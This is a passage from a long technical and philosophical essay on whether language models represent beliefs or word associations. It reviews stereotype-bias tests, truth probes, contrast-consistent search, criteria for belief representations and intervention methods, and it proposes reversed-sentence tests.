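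They also tried to make the aligned 8B model represent race. Replacing its hidden states for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and this worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced them to 42.4%. (The paper's introduction credits injected activations with a reduction of 54.9%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points from fine-tuning.)

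The replacement experiment is better evidence for their explanation than the fine-tuning experiment, because the fine-tuning examples often mentioned discrimination and so taught the model more than what the words referred to. A problem for both experiments is that the aligned 8B model, whose hidden states they examined, didn't show the contrast they were trying to explain. It was biased in 61.1% of its direct answers, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

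Still, these results change how we should interpret the earlier ones. Bai and colleagues found the strongest racial bias for the word "black" and a smaller bias for names of African origin, so some of the bias may have come from an association between the colour black and bad things. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This makes sense if the aim is to protect users, but a pairing they count as biased is not evidence of a belief about Black people.

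This method couldn't have distinguished the two claims about nurses, because it identifies which sense of a word is active, and "nurse" and "women" have the same senses in both claims.

### How well word associations reflect hidden states

Researchers who can't inspect a model's hidden states might try to infer them from its word associations. Bai and colleagues compared the bias in GPT-4's pairings with the bias in embeddings for the same prompts, but they had no access to GPT-4's own embeddings and used those of two other OpenAI models. The correlation was 0.36, and it rose to 0.72 when they averaged over the prompts for each stereotype.

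*From Associations to Activations* avoids this problem by comparing each open model's responses with its own hidden states. The researchers collected over 17 million responses from eight models, using 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words out of 16 most closely related to a cue. In the free-association task, it produced five related words. The researchers then calculated how similar each pair of nouns was, both in the responses to them and in the model's hidden states. The average correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

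This is mildly encouraging for the tests by Bai and colleagues, which also make the model choose between given options. But the study wasn't about stereotypes, and its forced-choice task explicitly asked for related words. A model's hidden states also correlated more strongly with the other models' hidden states (0.74) than with its own responses. Much of what word associations reveal about a model may therefore be true of language models in general.

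These similarities ignore the order of the words, so the study couldn't have distinguished the two claims about nurses. The raw responses do depend on the order, but they measure only how easily each word brings up the other.

### Whether these biases are associations

One could reasonably call these biases associations. A model that rejects "women are bad at managing people" but gives Ben the management workshop resembles a person whose associations conflict with their sincere beliefs. The biases also depend heavily on wording. If a model believed something bad about Black people, we would expect the belief to affect its answers whether the prompt said "black" or "DeShawn". In Llama 3 70B, the bias against "black" disappeared when the prompt used names.

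Morehouse and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that psychology's distinction between implicit and explicit bias applies to language models. In people, implicit biases are more automatic and harder to control than explicit ones, but it isn't clear that a model has less control over pairing words than over answering a direct question. Developers may have trained the model to reject openly prejudiced statements. In that case, its rejection of a statement is evidence of safety training, not of whether it represents the claim as true. Some psychologists also think that people's implicit biases reflect the views of their society, whereas their explicit ones reflect their own views. A language model learns from text by a vast number of people, so this contrast doesn't apply to it.

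Morehouse and colleagues also point out that different tests of the same bias often disagree. Models consistently pair male names with surgeons and female names with nurses, but in another study a model gave equally good résumés about the same score whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Morehouse and colleagues call tests like the one by Bai and colleagues "association-level", meaning that they measure links between words outside any practical task. The term doesn't imply that the model stores the link as an association in the philosophers' sense.

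Even for people, it is controversial whether implicit biases are associations. Mandelbaum, for example, argues that they have the structure of propositions.

The case for association seems strongest for "black" and negative words, where the bias depended on the word rather than the group. It is much weaker for NURSE and WOMAN. If a model represents the true claim that most nurses are women, that is enough to explain why it pairs "nurse" with Emily, without a separate association.

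### A test using employment figures

Morehouse and colleagues predict that association-level tests will closely match the actual gender distribution of the workforce, but they don't test this. The prediction could mean that a model's link between NURSE and WOMAN matches either the share of nurses who are women or the share of women who are nurses. Researchers could use the difference between these shares to test what the model represents.

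They can't do this by matching NURSE with WOMAN in the way recommended earlier for other pairs. The words are not equally common, and matching the sizes of the two groups would make the test useless. If there were exactly as many nurses as women, "most nurses are women" and "most women are nurses" would either both be true or both be false, because the same people belong to both groups. It is better to match two occupations with each other. Imagine a country with five million women and five million men:

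| | Nurses | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of them who are women | 90% | 30% |
| Share of all women who do this job | 1.8% | 6% |
| Share of them who are men | 10% | 70% |
| Share of all men who do this job | 0.2% | 14% |

A nurse is more likely than a farmer to be a woman, but a woman is more likely to be a farmer than a nurse. Now suppose that "nurse" and "farmer" are equally common words. Let $n$ be the number of passages that contain each of them, $n_w$ the number that contain "woman", and $n_{nw}$ and $n_{fw}$ the numbers that contain "woman" together with "nurse" and with "farmer". Then

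$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{nurse})}{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{farmer})} = \frac{n_{nw}/n}{n_{fw}/n} = \frac{n_{nw}}{n_{fw}} = \frac{n_{nw}/n_w}{n_{fw}/n_w} = \frac{P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{farmer} \mid \text{woman})}$$

A model that had learned only how often the words occur, alone and together, would have to rank the two occupations the same way in both directions. The correct rankings, based on the real shares, are opposite. To get both right, a model needs some information about how many nurses and farmers there are, beyond how often people write about them.

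The test could work as follows:

1. Researchers use official labour statistics to find pairs of occupations for which the two shares give opposite rankings. The words should be about equally common and have similar numbers of associates.
2. They ask the model to estimate the shares and drop any occupations it knows too little about.
3. They fit a bilinear probe to hidden states from separate prompts, using harmless pairs such as LEMON and YELLOW. The probe learns to predict what share of the first group belongs to the second, which is high for lemons that are yellow and low for yellow things that are lemons.
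4. They apply the probe to the occupations and to WOMAN and MAN, in both orders. Training on harmless pairs first, as Tang and colleagues did, means that the probe can't learn the stereotypes from its labels.

Including men rules out another shortcut. For women, a probe with separate weights for each concept could rank nurses above farmers when the occupation comes first, and below them when it comes second, just by detecting that nursing is a feminine job and that farmers are numerous. But when the occupation comes first, the same probe would also have to rank nurses above farmers for being men, which is wrong.

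The researchers could also ask the model to judge whole sentences, as long as they include false claims that sound right for different reasons:

| Claim | True? | Why a model might wrongly accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Most nurses are women | Yes | |
| Most women are nurses | No | The concepts are associated |
| Most farmers are women | No | The smaller group comes first |
| Most men are farmers | No | The concepts are associated |

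This version is easier to pass without representing the shares. A model could get all four right by accepting a claim only if the concepts are associated and the smaller group comes first.

To rule this out, researchers could put different figures in the prompt. Suppose a village has 100 women, 80 of whom are nurses, and its hospital employs those 80 women and 320 men as nurses. Most women in the village are nurses, but only a fifth of the nurses are women. If the model still preferred "most nurses here are women", it would be relying on the usual link between women and nursing rather than the figures in the prompt.

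## Testing for belief beyond order

A model has to represent which concept has which role even in claims it rejects, so a probe that reliably detects these roles would not show whether the model takes a claim to be true. Other probes try to detect whether it does, but researchers have mostly tested them on negated sentences, not reversed ones.

### Truth probes

Researchers train a truth probe much like the bird probe described at the start, except that each example is a whole sentence, labeled 1 if true and 0 if false. They usually give the probe the hidden state of the last token.

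Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote thousands of simple statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", which is false. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning about one subject. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b and added a seventh set of statements, about capitals. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer.

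They then tested negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would get 50%. The ranges cover three late layers:

| Subject | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A score well below 50% means the probe tended to get the answer backwards. If it had ignored "not" completely, it would have got about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would have been wrong whenever it was right about the original. The actual scores suggest that it often ignored "not". A measure of association would also ignore it, since EARTH, ORBIT and SUN are associated whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". The probe may have learned to detect whether the concepts in a sentence are associated,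 though Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that it learned something that correlates with truth.

More varied training sentences would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that they would solve the problem. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that detected any of these properties would do about as well on these sentences as a probe that detected truth.

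### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues (2022) developed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Whatever the model believes about the shape of the earth, it should represent one of these as true and the other as false. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the probe gives to $x$, training minimises the average over all $n$ pairs of two penalties:

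$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(1 - p(x_i^+) - p(x_i^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\right]$$

The first penalty is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For a single pair, the penalties might look like this:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First penalty | Second penalty | Total |
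|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show why the probe can't measure confidence. Even if the model leans only slightly towards the first statement, outputting 0.99 gives the probe a lower penalty. The penalties also stay the same if we swap the two columns of probabilities, so the probe can separate true statements from false ones without showing which are which.

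Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly better than when they asked the models directly. But GPT-J, the only model in their study with the usual chatbot design, averaged 62.1%.

A probe can get a perfect score with this method just by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues treated the negated and non-negated sentences as separate groups, subtracted each group's average hidden state from every hidden state in that group, and rescaled the results. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30b, their probe still separated the sentences by negation. At one layer, it gave sentences without negation an average of 0.990 and negated ones an average of 0.012, although only about half of each group were true. Its accuracy across the three layers was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible.

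Those figures come from a small neural network, and a linear probe couldn't have used quite the same shortcut. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state of a group. After the subtraction, a linear probe's average score before squeezing is

$$\operatorname{mean}\left[w \cdot (h - \mu) + b\right] = b$$

for both groups, so it can't be high for one and low for the other. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods, and none was much better than chance.

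They also argue that no version of the method could single out truth, because many other properties satisfy the same constraint. For example, a sentence is either both true and commonly believed, or it isn't, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore satisfy the constraint perfectly.

Using reversed sentences as the pairs doesn't solve this. "Germany borders France" and "France borders Germany" are both true, while "Every robin is a fish" and "Every fish is a robin" are both false. The first penalty would apply whenever the probe classified either pair correctly.

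### Four criteria for a belief

In a later paper, the same two researchers set out what a probe would have to find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly correct where the model should know the answer | Use simple, settled facts |
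| Coherence | The readings are consistent with one another | Negate, combine and reword sentences |
| Uniformity | The same probe works for different subjects | Train on cities and test on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as a belief | Change the representation and see how the model's output changes |

Accuracy applies only to some questions because a model can believe false things. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but we would not assume that they are right about monetary policy.

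Uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would struggle to find all of these representations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence that models do something like this, as the best probe vector for statements about cities differed from the best one for their negations.

The use criterion matters because an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and wouldn't invest based on them. To test for use, researchers could ask a model what to take on a walk in the rain, while altering its hidden state so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model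 then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

A model's mistakes can also provide evidence that it uses what a probe detects. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes that test whether a model represents its own answer as correct. Models tended to take back answers that the probes classified as incorrect, even when the answers were correct. Pushing the hidden states towards "incorrect" made the models much more likely to take an answer back, and pushing them towards "correct" had the opposite effect. This is better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy alone, because the probes helped predict the models' behaviour even when their classifications were wrong.

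Testing for order is part of testing for coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a probe should give the same score to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But a probe that detects only an association between CUP and DOG would also pass this test, because the association ignores how the two are arranged. Researchers therefore also need a sentence that should get a different score, such as "the dog is to the right of the cup".

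### Evidence on all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models of the usual chatbot design against the four criteria. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the residual stream (the running hidden state that every layer adds to) and to the outputs of single attention heads (the units within a layer that bring in information from other tokens).

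The results were mostly favourable, especially for single attention heads, though coherence was only moderate. Large models clearly distinguished true sentences from false ones, and pushing their activations along the probe vectors reliably changed their behaviour. Training probes on diverse data produced vectors that were consistent across subjects.

This is a much better outcome than Levinstein and Herrmann got in 2023. But coherence, the criterion that bears most directly on order, had the weakest result. The result for uniformity also depended on diverse training data, which favours whatever vector works best across all the subjects. A probe trained only on cities that also worked for numbers would be stronger evidence that the model has a single representation of truth. A large model also has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and some will score well by chance, so the precaution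 for choosing layers applies to heads too.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing attitudes such as belief to language models under some philosophical theories, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and a minimal version presumably requires only part of the role that beliefs play in people. Someone who thinks that beliefs require consciousness could accept the results and still deny that the models believe anything.

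### Truth judgements in context

Smoke is still associated with fire when a text denies that there is smoke, but we can no longer infer fire from it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) in effect tested truth probes for this difference in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo-7B.

They gave a model a premise, described as correct or incorrect, and then probed its hidden state for a second statement. In one dataset, the premises were scientific facts that helped answer a school question. In the other, the premises described a picture that the model couldn't see. For example, if "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes the picture, then the children are wet.

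If the premise implies the second statement, rejecting the premise can't make that statement more likely. Write $Q$ for the premise and $H$ for the other statement. Then $P(H \mid Q) = 1$, so

$$P(H) = P(Q) + P(H \mid \text{not } Q)\,\bigl(1 - P(Q)\bigr) \;\geq\; P(H \mid \text{not } Q)$$

The probes often broke this rule on the pictures. For the smaller Llama 2, one of the most consistent probes gave statements that followed from the premise an average score of 0.88 when the premise was correct and 0.68 when it was incorrect. The average for all statements without a premise was 0.50. Schouten and colleagues also measured how far a rejected premise moved the score in the wrong direction, counting moves in the right direction as zero. On the pictures, this averaged 44% of the effect of an accepted premise, compared with 8% on the science questions.

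For the pictures, merely mentioning children in water seems to have made "the children are wet" look truer, even when the prompt rejected the description. We would expect this from an association. But a more charitable explanation is that rejecting "Four children are playing in some water" can still suggest that the picture shows children in water, because the speaker may only mean that there are five children.

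That explanation doesn't cover premises that should have had no effect. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise's letters with random characters, the same probe's scores still moved about 40% as much as they did with the real premise. An unrelated premise moved them about half as much as the real one. For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text often moved the scores about as much as relevant text.

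In the larger Llama 2, Schouten and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of accepted premises towards false. Statements that followed from those premises became up to about ten percentage points less likely, and statements that contradicted them became more likely. So the model seems to use these representations when it draws conclusions. But Schouten and colleagues think the probes were too inconsistent to support the claim that they reveal beliefs. The models tested are old and have at most 13 billion parameters, so newer ones may be more consistent.

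### Replacing "not" with a meaningless word

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether contrast-consistent probes respond to what "not" means or just to its presence. They paired harmful claims about groups of people with safe ones and added "Yes" or "No" after each. Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the probe's scores for the safe claim with each ending, and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ its scores for the harmful claim. They calculated two measures:

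$$\text{contradiction index} = s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$$

$$\text{polar consistency} = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_Y - h_N)^2 + (s_N - h_Y)^2\right]$$

The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. Polar consistency is close to zero if saying yes to one claim gets about the same score as saying no to the other, and it is negative if the two endings favour different claims. The first three rows below are their own examples:

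| Pattern | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe claim | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful claim | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

A probe that favors neither a claim nor its negation gets an ideal score for polar consistency, so neither measure is enough by itself. The measures also don't show which claim the probe classifies as true.

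In one dataset, the two claims in each pair differed only by the word "not". The word appeared in 53% of the harmful claims and 48% of the safe ones, so detecting it wouldn't have helped much to tell them apart. Sadiekh and colleagues then replaced every "not" with "ttt", which removes the contrast in meaning but leaves an extra word in the same place.

They tested 16 models. In the large ones, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the replacement worsened polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by an average of 0.322. Switching to a dataset that also included freely worded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The replacement did not worsen the scores in models whose probes had barely separated the claims to begin with.

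This suggests that the hidden states of the larger models reflect how "not" changes a claim, which a list of active concepts would not. But "ttt" could also disrupt the hidden states because it is odd to find in the middle of a sentence. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other random tokens, but those would be odd too. A better replacement would be an ordinary word that doesn't change what is claimed, such as "really".

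The probes may also have detected hostility rather than truth. Harmful claims tend to be hostile, and adding "not" can make a hostile sentence friendly. Testing neutral pairs such as "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" would avoid this problem.

### The reversed-sentence test

"Every robin is a bird" and "Every bird is a robin" contain the same words, but only the first is true. A truth probe that picks up word association should score them alike, whereas one that tracks the claim should score them differently. "Every" is safer than "a" in these sentences, because "A bird is a robin" could mean that some bird is a robin, which is true.

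Levinstein and Herrmann, Schouten and colleagues and Sadiekh and colleagues all varied negation in their experiments, not which concept came first. The scores below are therefore invented. They show what four probes might do, each detecting something different:

| Sentence | True? | Association | Specific word first | Specific word first, reversed by "not" | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every robin is a bird | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
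| Every bird is a robin | No | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not every robin is a bird | No | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not every bird is a robin | Yes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first two sentences rule out association, but not a probe that just prefers the more specific word to come first. The negated sentences help because "not" should reverse the order gap. To measure this, we can subtract the gap for the negated sentences from the gap for the others and halve the result:

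$$\begin{aligned}
D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{ & \left[s(\text{every robin is a bird}) - s(\text{every bird is a robin})\right] \\
& - \left[s(\text{not every robin is a bird}) - s(\text{not every bird is a robin})\right]\big\}
\end{aligned}$$

If a bias toward one order adds the same amount to both gaps, it cancels out of $D$. The probe that responds only to whether the specific word comes first has a gap of 0.8 both times, so $D = 0$. The probe that tracks the claim has gaps of 0.8 and −0.8, so $D = 0.8$.

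A probe could still get 0.8 by combining two shortcuts, as in the fifth column. Other pairs can expose it:

| Pair | Association | Specific word first | Specific word first, reversed by "not" | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bird | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robin and fish | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Germany and France, with "borders" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is false both that every robin is a fish and that every fish is a robin, so order shouldn't matter. A probe that gives this pair a large $D$ is reacting to how general the words are. Order shouldn't matter for the two countries either, because bordering is symmetric. Here both affirmed sentences should also score high and both negated ones low. A probe that has learned to treat one order of every pair as false would fail this check.

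Researchers could run the test as follows:

1. They train the truth probe on other subjects, such as cities and chemical elements, and include negated sentences. If they trained it on kinds of animals, it could learn the shortcuts from its labels.
2. They put each test sentence into a frame with a fixed ending, such as "It is correct to say that every robin is a bird, according to the facts." They read the hidden state of the full stop, so that the last words are the same for both orders.
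3. They ask the model about each fact and drop those it gets wrong.
4. They calculate $D$ for many pairs of each type and compare the one-way relations with the two controls.

Familiarity is harder to control for. "Every robin is a bird" is a more likely sentence than "Every bird is a robin", so a probe that detects how plausible a text sounds could pass every part of the test. Researchers could look for pairs where the false order sounds just as natural, perhaps "Every square is a rectangle" and "Every rectangle is a square", but such pairs may be rare.

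The cup and the dog offer a way around this, because neither arrangement is more familiar than the other. Researchers could keep the test sentence the same and reverse the order in the text before it:

| Text before the test sentence | Is "The dog is to the left of the cup" true? |
|---|---|
| The cup is to the right of the dog | Yes |
| The dog is to the right of the cup | No |
| It is false that the dog is to the left of the cup | No |

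The first two texts contain the same words, and the test sentence doesn't change, so neither association nor the familiarity of the test sentence can explain a difference in score. The probe also can't succeed by matching a repeated phrase, because the texts use "right" and the test sentence uses "left". The third text contains the test sentence word for word but presents it as false. A probe that responds to mere mention would give the sentence a high score, much as the probes that Schouten and colleagues tested often did after rejected descriptions of pictures.

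This version tests only what the model takes from a text it has just read. The robins are still needed to test for beliefs the model acquired in training.

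## Checking a probe's verdict by intervention

A probe could pass all the tests with robins, cups and dogs and still detect something that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and see how its output changes.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes something from a model's computation, and steering adds something. For a linear probe with vector $w$, researchers can ablate a hidden state $h$ by subtracting whatever part of it lies along $w$, or steer it by adding a multiple of $w$:

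$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w$$

After ablation, $w \cdot h$ is zero, so the probe gives every text the same score. Steering raises or lowers the score by an amount that depends on $\alpha$. In both cases, the model continues its computation from the altered state.

If ablating the probe's direction changes the output, the model was probably using something along that direction. If the output stays the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had another copy elsewhere. Steering shows whether changing the probe's reading changes the output in the expected way, as it did when Mendozza and Søgaard steered models along truth probes. Both methods can disrupt a model just by creating hidden states that don't normally occur, so researchers should repeat them with random vectors of the same length.

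These methods need a vector, and the bilinear probe has a grid of weights instead. But if we hold one of the two concepts fixed, the order gap does have a vector. Let $s$ be Max's hidden state and $o$ be Leo's. As before, $S$ and $A$ are the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the grid. Then

$$\text{gap} = 2\, s^\top A o = s \cdot g \qquad \text{where } g = 2Ao$$

Steering Max's state along $g$ changes the gap, but it may also change the symmetric part of the score, $s \cdot So$. To avoid this, researchers can remove the part of $g$ that lies along $So$:

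$$v = g - \frac{g \cdot So}{\lVert So \rVert^2}\, So$$

Since $v \cdot So = 0$, steering along $v$ changes only the gap. Suppose Max is Leo's father and researchers use $v$ to lower the gap for fatherhood. If the model uses what the probe measures, it should become less likely to complete "Max is the father of" with "Leo" and more likely to complete "Max is the son of" with "Leo". A change in how strongly the two names are associated would raise or lower both probabilities together.

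### Removing what feeds the probe

A probe's score and the model's output can depend on different parts of the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message. The model may represent the message as toxic even though the next word it predicts is "removed". They studied this in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, as follows:

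1. They trained linear probes for toxicity, for positive sentiment, for truthfulness, and for whether a question requires several steps of reasoning.
2. They replaced each feed-forward block with a substitute that builds the block's output from a small number of "features". Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as swear words.
3. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the most likely next word.
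4. They removed the features that fed only the probe, only the next word, or both.

The table shows the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B after each removal. The percentages are how often the most likely next word changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Features feeding only the probe | Features feeding only the next word | Features feeding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
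| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity and sentiment, removing the features that fed only the probe collapsed its score but never changed the next word. Removing the features that fed only the next word almost always changed the word and left the score unchanged. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and produces text through separable mechanisms.

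The last column suggests that this conclusion is too strong. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features changed the probe's score more than removing the features that fed only the probe. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score by 39 points, while removing the others lowered it by only 12. Gemma's truth probe therefore depended mostly on features that also helped choose the next word, as we would expect if the model uses what the probe detects. In Llama, the truth probe was only 55% accurate, so there was little signal to remove.

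The experiment's design also helps explain the clean split for toxicity. The researchers selected one group of features by their traced contribution to the next word, so removing those features was likely to change that word. They also removed more features from this group, about 347 per prompt, than from the group that fed only the probe, about 190. And the word after a quotation in a harassment report may not depend on whether the quotation is toxic. A better test would be to ask the model whether the quoted message is abusive, because the answer should depend on what the probe detects.

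An order gap could have the same problem. It might be large and reliable, yet come entirely from features that the model doesn't use to answer questions about order. Researchers could check by tracing the gap with $g$ as the probe vector, removing the features that produce it, and asking the model a question that depends on the order, such as whether Max or Leo is older.

Tracing can also show that a probe relies on a shortcut. Most of the toxicity probe's signal came from two features in the first layer. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong swear words and slurs, so the probe was largely detecting offensive vocabulary. Tracing the order gap between ROBIN and BIRD could show whether it comes mainly from a feature for general words.

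### Whether a link responds to reasons

Intervention can show that a model uses a link, but an association can affect output as much as a belief can. Looking at what can change the link is another way to tell the two apart, and it doesn't rely on order.

Psychologists weaken associations in two ways. In extinction, they repeatedly present one thing without the other, such as a bell without food. In counterconditioning, they pair something pleasant with something unpleasant, or the reverse. Good arguments shouldn't weaken an association, as in the earlier example of SALT and PEPPER.

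Repeated experience can change both beliefs and associations, so only a response to reasons distinguishes them. A failure to respond is weaker evidence of an association, because people often keep a belief despite good arguments against it.

Mandelbaum uses this test to argue that people's implicit biases aren't associations. He draws on several experiments:

- Gawronski and colleagues (2005) taught people to dislike a stranger, then told them that this stranger disliked someone else. On an implicit test, people now liked that other person. If negative associations simply added up, they should have disliked both.
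- Briñol and colleagues (2009) gave people either strong or weak arguments for hiring more Black professors. Both texts mentioned Black professors equally often, but only the strong arguments reduced implicit racial bias.
- Gregg and colleagues (2006) showed one group 240 pairings of two invented tribes with words such as "barbaric" and "benevolent". They merely asked another group to suppose that one tribe was savage and the other peaceful. Both groups became equally biased. Counterconditioning then failed to undo the bias, but asking the second group to suppose the opposite weakened it.

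The last result is the hardest to explain by association, because a single supposition did as much as 240 pairings.

In *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, Madva (2015) replies that an argument can change an attitude without the attitude being sensitive to the argument's content. We can persuade someone to do something that lowers their blood pressure, but this doesn't make blood pressure sensitive to argument. A strong argument for hiring Black professors may produce many favourable thoughts, which then change the attitude as repeated pairings with something pleasant would. Briñol and colleagues explained their own result in much this way. Madva also objects that the studies supporting the belief view didn't check whether the effects lasted.

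He proposes two conditions that a belief should meet. It should respond differently to thoughts with different logical forms, such as "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason", and similarly to thoughts with the same logical form, even if the words come in a different order.

Implicit attitudes seem to fail the first condition. Moran and Bar-Anan (2013) showed people four kinds of alien, which appeared just before a scream started, a scream stopped, a melody started or a melody stopped. People said they preferred the aliens that stopped the scream to those that stopped the melody. On an implicit test, they preferred both kinds that appeared with the melody to both kinds that appeared with the scream. The implicit attitudes reflected which sound each alien had appeared with, regardless of whether the alien had started or stopped it.

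The evidence on the second condition is thinner. Mendoza and colleagues (2010) gave people a computer task in which they had to "shoot" only armed targets. Some rehearsed "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot", and others rehearsed "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun". Only the first plan improved accuracy. Madva suspects that what mattered was thinking of the gun before the shooting, though he acknowledges that the sentences differ in other ways and that this is a single study. Related research found that words for the cue in such a plan brought to mind words for the action, but not the reverse, so such plans are another way a link can become one-way without expressing a claim.

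The dispute is partly about why a reason works. To settle it, researchers need to compare texts that give different reasons in nearly the same words. This is easier with language models than with people, because every copy of a model can start in exactly the same state.

### Whether models think only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Their first premise is that a transition between two mental states is probably associative if it can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by reasons. Their second premise is that the transitions in language models are like this, which they defend by considering four ways of changing what a model does.

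**Continued pre-training** looks like extinction to them, as when their imaginary model reads Wikipedia and stops following "sleep" with "furiously".

**Fine-tuning** looks like counterconditioning. If human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing them.

Both comparisons fit the examples, but training text can also deny a link. "Toucans are not green" contains both concepts, so training on it repeatedly should strengthen the association between them and weaken the belief that toucans are green. We would have to test a given model to see which of these happens. In the successful family models, changing one marriage also changed who the children's father was, and it isn't clear how weakening a link between two names could do that.

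Sampling settings determine how a model picks a word from its probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. Gottlieb and colleagues say that changing the temperature doesn't directly change any particular transition, and compare it to stimulating a brain with electrodes. That seems right, and something similar applies to ablation and steering, which could disrupt an inference as easily as an association.

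Chatting is the difficult case. If a prompt says that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, a model can work out that 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that chatting ever changes a model rationally. They argue that a thinker can act for a reason only if it believes that reason. A model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, which don't change during a chat, so nothing the user says can become one of its beliefs.

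They also consider a weaker requirement, that a reason only has to redirect the model's attention. They reply that a shift of attention is rational only if an inference controls it, and whether models make inferences is the question at issue.

The argument from fixed weights seems unconvincing. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgement in its hidden states. Someone with severe amnesia who hears that a bridge is closed and takes another route has responded to a reason, even if they forget it ten minutes later and nothing in their long-term memory has changed.

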